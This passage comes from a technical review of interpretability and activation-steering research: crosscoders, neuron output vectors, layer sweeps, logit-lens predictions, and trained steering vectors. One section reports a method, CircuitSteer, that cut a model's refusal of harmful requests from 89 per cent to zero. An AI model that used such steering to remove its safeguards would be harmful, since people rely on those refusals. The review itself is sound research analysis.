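The fmxcoders beat both alternatives on all four models, but hiding layers made them worse at this task. On Pythia-410M, the best-scoring version's functional coherence was about as low as the standard crosscoder's. A dictionary can evidently represent concepts well while reading each mainly from one or two layers, so low functional coherence is not a fault in itself.

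The entries with high functional coherence are more useful evidence about the language model. In the Gemma fmxcoder, an entry for US states and cities scored 6.9 out of 8, one for negative words such as "regret" and "gruesome" scored 7.0, and one for verbs of advocacy scored 7.1. The training pushed the entries to use many layers, so these scores don't show how an unconstrained dictionary would read the concepts. But an encoder can't read something from a layer that doesn't contain it, so the scores suggest that nearly all of the eight layers hold information about these concepts. Carrying, turning and joint writing would all produce that result.

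Demou and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label what each entry stood for. Of the 16,384 entries in each crosscoder for Gemma, 3,319 had a shared meaning in the fmxcoder, compared with 405 in the standard version. For the other models, the fmxcoder had between 3 and 13 times as many such entries as the standard crosscoder. Demou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini does not always separate meaning from grammar reliably. Each result also comes from a single training run.

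Conclusions drawn from a dictionary also depend on how well it describes the model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured how much of a model's performance survived when a crosscoder's reconstructions replaced the real activations, using a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. On average, over 90 per cent survived at the first layer and 13 per cent at the last. That crosscoder had only 1,536 entries, so a larger one might do better, but an entry's direction at a late layer means little if the dictionary captures so little of what that layer does. Shi and colleagues cite a more worrying result, in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. They argue that strong claims about a feature require intervening on it and measuring a change in the model's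 behaviour.

### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

Neurons allow such an intervention without a dictionary. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its current activity. This vector is a column of the model's weights, so nobody has to estimate it from activations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic compare a neuron to a steering vector that the context switches on, and report that neuron vectors steer about as well as trained methods.

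Much of the earlier work on neurons focused on what activates them, which can be misleading because very different inputs can lead a neuron to add the same concept. One neuron at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

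Researchers tested whether layers share coordinates by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. If the coordinates differed, a vector that a neuron writes for "bridge" at layer 20 should mean something else when added at layer 12. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They concluded that neurons write in an approximately fixed basis, in which a given direction means much the same thing at most layers.

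This seems to contradict the tuned lens and the crosscoders, and Shone and Dunlap present it as an answer to that earlier work. Their evidence on whether the layers share coordinates is more direct, because they moved known vectors and observed the effect, while the earlier work relied on directions inferred from patterns in the activations. But the words "roughly" and "most layers" allow exceptions, and attention heads also write to the stream.

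The two sets of results can also both be right, because a concept can move between directions that each keep their meaning. Suppose one direction stands for *bridge* as the current word and another for *bridge* as the next word. Early layers might use the first and late layers the second. A crosscoder entry that is active on text about bridges would then have a direction that changes across layers, even though neither of the two directions changes its meaning. Similarly, the MLP that turns (4,0) into (4,2) adds a second direction for the bridge and leaves the first in place. The cosine between two bridge vectors made at different layers is therefore a poor test of whether those layers share coordinates, since a low cosine may only mean that the model represents bridges in more than one way.

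A fixed basis would also make joint writing easier, because parts written at layers 6, 7 and 8 can only add up to one concept if a direction means the same thing at all three. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This fits joint writing quite well, but many of the neurons could be in the same layer, and some could be amplifying what earlier neurons had written.

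### Whether the turning stops

A concept's direction may rotate mainly in the layers where the model is still building the concept, then stay roughly the same in later layers. Henry (2026), in *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, describes evidence for this from 17 concepts, such as negation, sentiment and deception. He located the layers where a concept separates most clearly from its opposite and the layer where its direction stops rotating. In 76 per cent of cases, the concept formed in more than one region of the network.

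Henry then disabled the concept at each of these layers and measured how much of the separation remained. In 304 of 442 cases (69 per cent) across 26 models, disabling it where the direction had settled removed more of the separation than disabling it at the clearest layer. For negation in GPT-2 XL, 59 per cent of the separation remained after disabling the concept at the clearest layer, and 31 per cent after disabling it one layer later. The pattern did not hold in Google's Gemma models, where disabling the concept at the settled layer had the larger effect in only 44 per cent of cases.

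If the stream had only carried negation up from the clearest layer, very little of it should have survived the intervention. Either the intervention missed part of the concept that lay along other directions, or later layers wrote it again. Rewriting by later layers could also explain Henry's main result. The settled layer comes later in the network, so fewer layers remain above it to rebuild what he removed. Disabling the concept there might therefore do more damage even if its direction had stayed the same from layer to layer.

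## What happens when a vector is added at different layers

Henry's test removed a concept at one layer after another. In a layer sweep, researchers instead add a steering vector at a single layer, score the model's answers to a set of prompts, and repeat this at the next layer. This gives a curve of success against depth, and people usually steer at the layer where it peaks.

The sweep measures whether the layers above can use the added vector, so the peak need not be where the model stores the concept. Suppose a classifier can detect the bridge concept from layer 12 to layer 30 of a 32-layer model, but only layers 14 to 20 act on it. A vector added at layer 25 would do little, even though the concept is present there, because layers 14 to 20 have already run. Adding the vector at layer 10 could work well, because the residual stream would carry it up to layer 14, even though the model has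 not yet represented the concept at layer 10.

A layer sweep usually changes the vector as well as the layer, because each layer gets a vector made from its own activations. A low score at layer 8 could mean that layer 8 is a bad place to steer, or just that the vector made there is bad.

### Averages over a thousand concepts

Scherbakov and colleagues ran a very large sweep with 1,035 of their concept pairs. They steered towards each side of every pair on 24 neutral prompts, at three strengths (0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 of the typical activation length) and at every layer in the middle third of three models. That comes to nearly six million steered answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept (c), how relevant it was to the prompt (i) and how fluent it was (f). The score was the harmonic mean:

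score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any rating is 0

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, while unreadable text scores 0 however vividly it expresses cruelty. At the best layer and strength, the average score was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma, close to the 1.2 that an answer rated 2, 1 and 1 would get. Steering doesn't account for all of these scores, because an unsteered answer can lean towards the target by chance.

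For concept expression alone, at strength 0.5, the results by layer were:

| Model | Layers in the model | Layers tested | Best layer | Layers within 10 per cent of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 12–24 | 19 | 16–24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 11–21 | 14 | 13–18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 14–28 | 22 | 20–27 |

For the average concept, steering works similarly well across a broad range of layers. In Qwen, this range reaches the last layer tested, so it may extend further. The sweep leaves out the final third of each model's layers, where steering is most like adding a logit bias.

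With stronger steering, answers expressed the concept more clearly but were less relevant and less fluent. When models were steered towards the second concept of a pair at strength 0.5 and each model's best layer, 47 per cent of Qwen's answers were highly repetitive, compared with 19 per cent of Llama's and 2 per cent of Gemma's.

Scherbakov and colleagues also tried to explain why the middle layers work. On ordinary stories, they measured how much each layer's MLP writes along the concept's direction at the final layer. These contributions were negative for eight to ten layers in a row and then turned positive, at layer 19 in Qwen, 15 in Llama and 23 in Gemma. Each of these is within one layer of the best steering layer. A vector added too early passes through layers that shrink it, and one added too late misses some of the layers that build on it. They turned this into a prediction for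 steering at layer r:

E(r) = Σ_(b≥r) m_b⁺ · Π_(r≤k<b) (1 + g_k)

Here m_b⁺ is the MLP's contribution at layer b, counted only if it is positive, and g_k is the contribution at layer k relative to what earlier layers have accumulated. The product is the share of the vector that reaches layer b. For example, five layers with g = −0.1 leave 59 per cent of the vector.

The predicted curve had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.96 with the measured one, which is impressive for a formula with no constants fitted to the steering results. The formula is less useful for choosing a layer, because the layers halfway up the three models (18, 16 and 21) are all on the plateau, so simply steering at the halfway point would have worked.

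### The best layer for one concept

An average over 1,035 pairs could have a broad plateau even if each concept had a narrow peak, because the peaks could be at different layers. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 concepts one by one, such as apathy and a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Some concepts could be steered at many combinations of layer and strength, while others had a narrow peak, and the best layers differed from concept to concept. A study that steers every concept at the same layer can therefore make some concepts look impossible to steer when they could be steered at another layer.

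Their vectors follow the recipe of the 2025 work on persona vectors. A language model turns a written description of a trait into pairs of opposing instructions and a list of questions. Five pairs and 100 questions give 500 difference vectors per layer. Following the persona-vector work among others, Robertson and colleagues first swept the layers at a fixed interval, trying every fifth layer at strengths of 1, 2 and 3. They then compared the results with how well the 500 difference vectors agreed at each layer:

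A(l) = the average of cos(v_i, v_j) over all pairs of difference vectors at layer l

The agreement score A is 1 if all the differences point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. Layers with high agreement at the last token of the prompt were much more likely to steer well. When an automatic search considered only the 15 layers with the highest agreement, it needed 8.2 trials on average to come within 5 per cent of its best result, down from 13.7. The best result hardly changed on average, but it was noticeably worse for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100. In most of these cases, agreement at the last prompt token and agreement over the answer varied across the layers in unrelated ways.

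Some concepts are hard to steer even at the best layer. Suppose the difference vectors for a single question have an average cosine of 0.8, while vectors from all questions together have 0.4. Each question then has a clear concept direction, but the direction differs between questions, so the average vector only partly matches each one. Robertson and colleagues call the ratio of the two numbers, here 2, the concept's granularity. Concepts with higher granularity took longer to tune (a correlation of 0.44) and ended with lower best scores (−0.46). The best layer can also vary between prompts, and *Where to Steer* (2026) trains a small model to choose it for each one.

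Other researchers choose layers by how well the activations separate texts with and without the concept. With vectors averaged over many tokens, *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) reports that steering at the layer with the clearest separation gave a median of 89 per cent of the improvement from the most effective layer. Trying the three layers with the clearest separation gave all of that improvement, with 15 steered runs instead of 110. The measure was less reliable for vectors made from prompts alone, and least reliable for those read at the last token. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses the steering vector as a classifier and steers only at layers where its F1 score is above 0.7.

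### Predicting the layer with the logit lens

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that a trained classifier was almost no help in choosing a layer to steer. On Gemma 2 2B, it separated the groups of prompts with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers did nothing. In 2,304 dimensions, a classifier can separate almost any two small groups, so its accuracy is a poor guide to which layer is better. Using the steering vector itself as the classifier is a more demanding test, which may be why it predicts the right layer better.

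Billa's alternative is logit-lens accuracy, the share of prompts for which the correct next token gets the highest logit at a given layer. Each prompt has a one-token answer, such as "Thursday" for "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". Billa then steered towards one target token with a difference-of-means vector and recorded how much that token's probability rose. Within a task, the correlation across layers between logit-lens accuracy and this steering effect was 0.63 to 0.92. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as Europe and Asia, the correlation between a concept's highest accuracy at any layer and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 on five models.

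In one demonstration, Billa added a vector for Paris rather than London to Gemma 2 2B. Adding it at layer 13, the middle of the network, changed nothing, but adding it at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

### Does steering work by promoting tokens?

Billa explains these results with an approximation:

logits(h + v) ≈ logits(h) + W_U · Norm(v)

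On this view, a steering vector works if its own logit for the target token is high, and the layers in between hardly matter, so steering would be an indirect form of logit bias. Two results support this. The plain logit lens found the best steering layer, or one almost as good, for four of five tasks, while the tuned lens, which corrects for changes of coordinates between layers, found the best layer for only one. The concept of odd and even numbers had moderate logit-lens accuracy, but steering had little effect on it, and its vector ranked more than 13,000 tokens above "odd".

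The high correlations are weaker support than they look, because concepts with almost no accuracy and almost no effect account for part of them. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 on two models, though it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on the other three. Accuracy and steering effect also both rise with depth, and controlling for depth reduced the pooled correlation across layers to 0.51. Under the approximation, the vector's own logit for the target should be what matters, but it predicted the effect less well (0.73 to 0.84) than logit-lens accuracy did.

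A more basic problem is that every target in these tests is a single token, and success means a higher probability for that token. A vector that made the model write about France without naming Paris would count as a failure. The tests can show that promoting tokens is one way for steering to work, but not that it is the only way. Billa did steer one behaviour that has no single target token, refusal in a small Llama. Across eight layers, the steering effect had a correlation of 0.945 with how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts, but this result does not test the logit lens as a predictor.

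For 20 concept pairs, Scherbakov and colleagues counted the words in Qwen's longer answers that were typical of stories about the target concept. These made up 1.87 per cent of the words in unsteered answers and 3.99 per cent at strength 0.5. Steering promotes a concept's words, but a larger increase correlated only weakly with a better steering score (0.36). The word counts alone can't show whether the change in words came before the change in the concept, because a model that has become more compassionate will also use more compassionate words. The vectors don't depend much on these words, however. When the team replaced the 60 most distinctive words of a pair with neutral nouns such as "thing" and recomputed the vector, its cosine with the original was 0.94 to 0.98 in eight of ten cases.

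The two studies also differ on which layers work best. Steering the middle layers worked well for Scherbakov's attitudes and traits, but the middle layer was useless for Billa's factual tasks on Gemma 2 2B, where the last few layers were best. The simplest explanation is that late steering acts much like a logit bias towards one answer, while middle-layer steering adds something that later layers can build on over many sentences. But the studies also used different prompts, vectors and scores. Scoring the same vectors both ways at every layer would be a much better test.

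### Moving a vector to another layer

Researchers can test a vector's quality separately from the choice of layer by adding it at a layer other than the one it came from. Shone and Dunlap did this with neurons and found that the neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning at most layers. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that directions from a sparse autoencoder for layer 50 of the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B worked better when added at layer 33.

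If the two layers used unrelated coordinates, the directions from layer 50 should have been little better than noise at layer 33, so this is decent evidence that the directions keep some of their meaning 17 layers earlier. But it is poor evidence that moving vectors to earlier layers generally improves steering, since the researchers were studying how models recover from steering in the middle of an answer and chose layer 33 partly because the recoveries were clearer there. They suggest that an earlier addition leaves more layers to process the change and perhaps correct it.

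### Why strengths add up

Adding 0.1v at each of ten consecutive layers leaves about v in the stream if nothing cancels it, the same total as adding v once. The first layer receives 0.1v, the second 0.2v and the last v, an average of 0.55v. Adding v once, at the first of these layers, gives all ten the full v. Spreading the vector out therefore changes the input to the earlier layers less, provided the strength of the single addition is divided by the number of layers.

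With a separate vector for each layer, the total depends on how well the vectors align. If n vectors of length 1 all have a cosine of c with one another, and each has strength s, then

length of the total = s√(n + n(n − 1)c)

Ten unit vectors, each added at strength 0.1, have a sum of length 1 if they are identical, 0.74 if each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, and 0.32 if they are all at right angles.

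Adding the same vector at several layers gives the largest total, but that vector may not match the concept's direction at every layer. Separate vectors avoid this mismatch, but they accumulate, so layer 20 also receives the vectors added at layers 10 to 19. If concept directions drift as much as the crosscoder results suggest, part of that sum doesn't point in the concept's direction at layer 20. One way to avoid the build-up is to add the full vector at the first layer and then, at each later layer, only the change from the previous layer's vector, v_l − v_(l−1). The running total at each layer then equals that layer's vector, unless the layers in between cancel some of it.

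Training the vectors for all layers together avoids having to work this out. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained vectors to imitate the effect of a prompt, and those trained for all layers together were almost at right angles to those trained for one layer alone. This makes sense because a vector trained alone has to produce the whole effect, while vectors trained together can each produce part of it. Different ways of training all the layers together also gave dissimilar vectors at the same layer, even when the resulting activations closely matched those from the prompt. A jointly trained vector is therefore weak evidence of how the model represents the concept at that layer.

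Many researchers compromise by steering at a few layers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) steers at five consecutive layers because a single-layer sweep showed the effect spread across neighbouring layers. *TopoSteer* (2026) chooses layers from the arrangement of their difference vectors, without steering trials, and adds to each chosen layer that layer's own difference of means.

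### CircuitSteer

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, argue that separate vectors fail when they point in incompatible directions, and they select directions to prevent this. They start with sparse autoencoders at several layers, such as 6, 12, 18 and 24 of Gemma 2 2B. They link two dictionary entries from successive selected layers if both are active on the same prompt and their directions have a cosine above 0.1. They keep the 30 links most specific to prompts with the target behaviour. For each layer, they average the directions of the remaining entries to get a steering vector, and they apply all the vectors with the same strength.

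A cosine of 0.1 is an angle of 84 degrees, so directions described as "aligned" here can be nearly perpendicular. The threshold still excludes opposed and unrelated pairs, because unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have cosines of about ±0.02.

The team tried to reduce toxicity, anger and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). They ran eight tests, using two datasets for toxicity and one for each of the others on two models. A method passed if it clearly reduced the behavior without ruining the text. To measure the damage, they divided the steered text's perplexity, or how hard it is to predict, by that of unsteered text, and accepted ratios from 0.01 to 1.5. CircuitSteer was the only method to pass all eight tests, although some other method achieved a larger reduction in five of them. The lower limit is very lenient. On Llama, CircuitSteer's ratio for toxicity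 was often near 0.1, and text that predictable may well be repetitive.

To find out whether the benefit came from alignment or just from using more layers, they steered with plain difference-of-means vectors at the same layers. On toxic prompts with Gemma, at a fixed strength of −3, the results were:

| Layers steered | CircuitSteer: reduction | CircuitSteer: perplexity ratio | Difference of means: reduction | Difference of means: perplexity ratio |
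|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.75 | 0.101 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.84 | 0.101 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 0.071 | 0.97 | 0.101 | 3.83 |
| 4 | 0.086 | 0.92 | 0.101 | 6.37 |

The last column shows how much the text can suffer when strengths add up across layers. But the difference of means seems to have reached its full effect when added at one layer, so adding it at the other three could only make the text worse. The two kinds of vector can also have very different lengths, so the same multiplier can give them different strengths. A fairer test would reduce the strength at each layer as the number of layers grows.

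Saadatinia and colleagues also tried seven strengths, including zero, with all four layers. On toxic prompts, the difference of means gave acceptable text at only one nonzero strength, but at that strength it reduced toxicity by 0.232, about twice CircuitSteer's 0.113. Testing strengths closer together might have revealed more settings that worked. On sycophancy, the difference of means gave no acceptable text at any nonzero strength, while CircuitSteer reduced sycophancy by 0.057. CircuitSteer is much easier to tune, but these results don't show that it is always more effective.

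The CircuitSteer paper concludes that alignment is necessary, which is too strong. Dropping the cosine requirement made the method worse in three of four tests but better on toxicity with Gemma (0.088 without the requirement, 0.075 with it). Steering at several layers also wasn't always better than steering at one. On sycophancy with Llama, a single-layer version achieved a reduction of 0.193 with almost no change in perplexity. The full method achieved a reduction of 0.128 with a perplexity ratio of 1.49.

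CircuitSteer had its largest effect on refusal, which it cut from 89 per cent of harmful requests to zero. With a single-layer difference-of-means vector at the same multiplier, the model refused 92 per cent. However, CircuitSteer took its vectors from the first token of the answer, comparing the same harmful request with and without an instruction to comply, while the single-layer vector compared harmful prompts with harmless ones. Ye and colleagues found that the source of a vector matters a great deal, so the number of layers may explain only part of the gap.

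### One layer against all layers

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, compared steering at one layer with steering at every layer. They steered OLMo 2 7B to write answers that contradict their source documents, in order to train a detector for such answers. At each layer, they used a difference-of-means vector scaled to length 1. The best detectors performed nearly the same, with an AUROC of 0.692 for one-layer steering and 0.697 for all-layer steering. The best strength was much higher for one layer (9.0) than for all layers (0.7).

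The formula for the total length helps explain this. The model has 32 layers, so vectors at strength 0.7 would add up to a length of 22.4 if they all pointed the same way, and about 4 if they were all at right angles to each other. The best single-layer strength lies between the two, as one would expect if the vectors were partly aligned. The comparison is rough because a vector added at layer 30 has far fewer layers left to act on than one added at layer 6, which gave the best single-layer result.

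Steering at every layer removes the need to search for a layer, but the strength must still be chosen carefully. When Deshpande and colleagues steered at every layer, stronger steering made the text less coherent and, in seven of eight combinations of model and concept, made answers to different prompts more alike. The comparison with one-layer steering covered only one concept and measured how well the text trained a detector, so it doesn't show which approach produces better writing. *First-Order Steering* (2026) reports that steering at all layers, with their vectors computed together, improved control on some models but not others.

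## What tracing shows about how a steering vector changes the output

A layer sweep shows at which layers steering works, but not how the vector's effect passes through later layers to the output. To trace this, researchers compare activations from steered and unsteered runs on the same text, or add the vector to only some parts of a layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* uses both methods on vectors trained with reinforcement learning.

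The researchers froze the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and added a vector of zeros to the residual stream after one layer. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems and a program checked the results. Training then adjusted the vector to make the better-than-average answers to each problem more likely. The researchers ran this separately for each of Qwen's 28 layers and for each of the 32 layers of an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, were:

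| Setup | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Vector at the final layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector at the layer before it | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Vectors at all layers, trained together | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full training of the weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

One vector at one layer therefore gives most of the benefit of training the whole model. These scores use ordinary sampling, so part of that benefit comes from making the model less random. Untrained Qwen scores 24.8 per cent if it always picks the most likely token.

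In Qwen, vectors at two layers near the top, 23 and 24 (counting from 0), reached only about 21 per cent. The researchers traced the problem to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25. A vector trained just after that step did about as well as those at neighbouring layers.

### A bias towards one opening word

A vector added at the final layer acts almost as a fixed logit bias, but in Qwen it still closed just over half the gap between no training and full training.

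Most of the steering vector's effect came from one token, "To". It was the top token when the researchers multiplied the vector by the unembedding matrix. Across 1,000 problems, the vector also raised the probability of "To" more than that of any other token, mainly at the start of the answer. The vector raises the logit of "To" at every position, but a fixed bias has little effect on a token that is very unlikely to begin with. "To" is a natural way to open a solution ("To find the area, …") but rarely fits in the middle of an equation.

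The researchers checked that the word itself mattered by adding "To" to the end of each prompt and running the untrained model. Its score rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75 per cent of the final-layer vector's gain. A logit bias applied only at the first position, and strong enough to force "To" there, would have the same effect. Adding this one word gives over a third of the improvement from full training, presumably because an answer that opens this way tends to continue with a worked solution.

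The effect was weaker in Llama. Its final-layer vector closed only about a fifth of the gap, and mainly raised the probability of "Step" as the first token. Starting the answer with "Step" also helped the untrained model, and helped more than the vector did when the model always picked the most likely token. The researchers suggest that the vector disturbs later tokens because it can't be applied to the first one alone. That is plausible, but the vector was easy to beat in that setting because it barely improved the untrained model's score, from 21.5 to 21.6 per cent.

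### How the shift changes on its way up

Vectors at many different layers gave similar scores. One possible reason is that a vector added at layer 10 turns, by layer 20, into the vector that training would have found at layer 20. To test this, the researchers measured the shift that steering causes at each later layer l, for each token x:

Δ_l(x) = h'_l(x) − h_l(x)

They first measured the cosine between each token's shift and the average shift over all tokens. At the layer where the vector is added, the cosine is 1, because every token receives the same vector. For a vector added at layer 10 of Qwen, it was 0.85 one layer later, 0.4 near the top and 0.7 at the end. The square of this cosine is roughly the share of the shift's squared length that all tokens have in common. That share was only about 16 per cent near the top, with the rest depending on the text, and about half at the end.

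The researchers then compared the shifts with the vectors trained at later layers. The shift from layer 14 had a cosine of 0.53 with the vector trained at layer 15, 0.23 with the one at layer 17 and 0.11 with the one at layer 20. A cosine of 0.11 is above chance, but it means the two directions are nearly perpendicular, so an early vector doesn't turn into the later ones.

This doesn't prove that the layers steer in different ways, because two perpendicular vectors at the same layer can have the same effect. Earlier work found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all made a model write code. The researchers therefore trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 of Qwen, constrained to be perpendicular to the originals. Accuracy fell with each additional vector, so direction matters at those layers. However, the original vectors were trained without this constraint, so the new ones would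 probably have done somewhat worse in any case.

The shifts become more alike at the top of the network. The researchers averaged the shift at the top for each steering layer in Qwen. The averages for any two layers below the final one had a cosine of at least 0.75, while the final-layer vector had a cosine of about 0.21 with the rest. So vectors from layers below the final one push the output in much the same direction on average, even though they start out very different.

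There is good evidence that steering below the final layer does more than a fixed logit bias can. Training a vector at the final layer reached only 29.4 per cent, compared with 40.1 per cent at the best layer. A fixed vector at the final layer can supply the average shift, so training there should have done about as well if that were all that mattered. Unless training missed a much better vector, a good part of the benefit must come from the part of the shift that varies with the text.

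### Patching the last layer

The vector at the next-to-last layer is the easiest to trace of those added before the last layer, because only one layer comes after it. The researchers used patching, which here means adding the vector at chosen points inside the last layer to see which parts must receive it for steering to work.

Adding the vector after the whole layer, so that neither attention nor the MLP could process it, had an effect similar to that of the final-layer vector. Adding it between attention and the MLP kept over half of the gain. The researchers also tried adding it to the queries, keys or values of one attention head at a time. In Qwen, only adding it to the values of one head made a real difference, and this accounted for the rest of the gain.

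That seems to show that attention matters, but the algebra suggests otherwise. A head's weights a_s over the positions s add up to 1. If W stands for the matrices that turn an activation into what the head writes, then adding v at every position gives

Σ_s a_s W(x_s + v) = Σ_s a_s W x_s + Wv

where x_s is the activation at position s. (This leaves out the normalisation before attention.) The extra term Wv is the same wherever the head looks. The head therefore only converts v into another fixed vector and adds that to the stream before the MLP. A vector trained at that point should then do the whole job without attention, and it did, scoring 38.8 per cent against 36.9 for the original.

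The effect of the last layer therefore comes mainly from its MLP. The vector also reaches the unembedding matrix directly, so the paper overstates the MLP's role when it attributes almost the entire effect of the vector to the MLP at one point. If the direct route contributes as much as the final-layer vector, it accounts for about 15 of the 23 points gained.

When the vector passed through the MLP, it changed more than the opening word. In the examples from Qwen, it still favoured "To" at the start, but it also favoured "calculations" over "solution" in the middle of an answer, perhaps keeping the model from finishing too soon. Elsewhere it favoured newlines and the marker that starts a comment in Python code. Even with only one MLP, the favoured token depended on the text so far.

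Llama was harder to trace. Its vector kept about 70 per cent of the gain without attention, and no single head accounted for the rest. A vector trained after attention did about as well as the original (19.9 against 20.1 per cent), so either attention isn't needed or several heads contribute together.

The study's main limitation is that its vectors were trained to increase reward, not derived from a concept. Training keeps whatever raises the reward, including a trick such as starting with "To", so the resulting vector need not represent anything. A difference-of-means vector for honesty or bridges could change the output through a different mechanism. The patching also covers only the last layer, while the most effective vectors were in the middle layers of Qwen and the lower half of Llama.

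### What attention heads copy and where they look

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced steering vectors for the concept of refusal from the middle layers of three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They separated which tokens the attention heads attend to (the queries and keys) from what the heads copy from those tokens (the values).

At each step, the researchers ran the model without steering, saved either the attention weights or the value vectors, and put them into the steered run. Replacing the attention weights, which set how much each head draws from each position, reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83 per cent on average. Replacing the value vectors, which hold the information the heads copy, reduced it by 64 per cent. Most of that reduction came from the steering vector itself passing through the value matrices, since removing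 only this part reduced the effect by 47 per cent. Keeping the vector out of the MLPs' inputs reduced it by 45 per cent, so both the value matrices and the MLPs matter for this concept.

The algebra above helps explain why it hardly matters which positions the heads attend to. Cheng and colleagues added the vector at every token, so each head copies much the same Wv from any position. A method that steers only one position might depend far more on attention patterns, because a head has to attend to that position to copy anything from it.

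Cheng and colleagues also applied the logit lens to steering vectors after passing them through the value matrices of individual heads (Wv). One trained vector for Gemma 2 2B was unreadable by itself, with top tokens such as "httphttps" and the Finnish word for "sources". After passing through the value matrices of single heads, it gave "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never". An unreadable steering vector can therefore still contain a concept that becomes readable once later heads transform it. The researchers picked these words from each head's top 20, so the full lists are less tidy. They tested only refusal, at one layer per model, and caution that some findings may not apply to other concepts.

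### Similar results from vectors with different tokens

Researchers often use the logit lens to explain what a trained vector does. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) did so in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, which preceded their *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They trained vectors for all layers together on mathematics problems. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with either steering or full training. Under the logit lens, the vector at layer 2 was closest to programming terms and names, the one at layer 17 to words such as "correctness", and the one at layer 30 to "because" and "therefore". They took this to mean that the model checks its steps in the middle layers and links its statements near the end.

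This is weak evidence. Sinii and colleagues asked another language model to sort the top 50 tokens of each vector into topics, and it might well have found topics for a random vector too. They also warn that later layers may change the signal, so the tokens can be misleading.

*Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, September 2026) gives a better reason for doubt. The paper describes vectors trained without correct answers. The model answered each problem many times, and training rewarded the answers that agreed with the majority. On MATH-500, which was used for both training and testing, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.7 per cent with this method, compared with 75.5 per cent when correct answers set the reward.

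They then compared one set of label-free vectors with a set trained on 40,000 problems with known answers, following Sinii's recipe. In a matched test on MATH-500, the unsteered model scored 46.8 per cent, the label-free vectors 72.0 and the labelled ones 75.6. With either set, the model solved the same 129 of the 266 problems it had got wrong unsteered. It solved another 17 with only the label-free vectors, and another 26 with only the labelled ones. If the two sets had worked independently, the overlap would have been about 85. Some problems are easier than others, which would raise the overlap, but the two sets clearly have similar effects.

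The cosine similarity between the label-free and labelled vectors was between 0.22 and 0.33 in the earliest layers and about zero at the final one. Vakada and colleagues list the top tokens at five depths in the last quarter of the network, and the two sets of vectors have none in common. The label-free vectors favoured "solve", "boxed" and "Therefore", while the labelled ones favoured "simplify" and "To", or gave only noise. A vector's top tokens are therefore a poor guide to which problems it will help with. The difference in tokens may not be due to removing the labels, because the two sets of vectors also differed in training data and algorithm.

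In one case, the tokens do seem to match the behaviour. Vakada and colleagues also trained vectors on mathematics questions about pictures, and the top token of the final-layer vector was "0". In their check, the steered model answered 0 to all 49 questions about the age gap between two people in a photo. A bias towards "0" would produce this, but they did not test the connection.

### Rebuilding a vector from its tokens

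Tasks that need a different word for each input can test whether a steering vector only favours a fixed set of tokens. A vector for opposites, for example, has to make the model answer "big" with "small" and "hot" with "cold", which a fixed logit bias can't do.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found vectors that could do this. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, several examples of a task followed by a new word. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the model could no longer easily work out the task. One attention head at a time, they replaced the head's output with its average output on the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads that raised this probability most.

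Given a word but no examples of the task, GPT-J answered correctly 5.5 per cent of the time across six tasks. Adding the function vector a third of the way through the network raised this to 57.5 per cent. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These figures include only words that the models handled correctly when given ten examples, so the vectors triggered abilities that the models already had.

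The effect fell sharply when the vector was added at late layers. If it had worked by promoting tokens directly, it should have worked there too. The drop suggests that later layers have to carry out the task.

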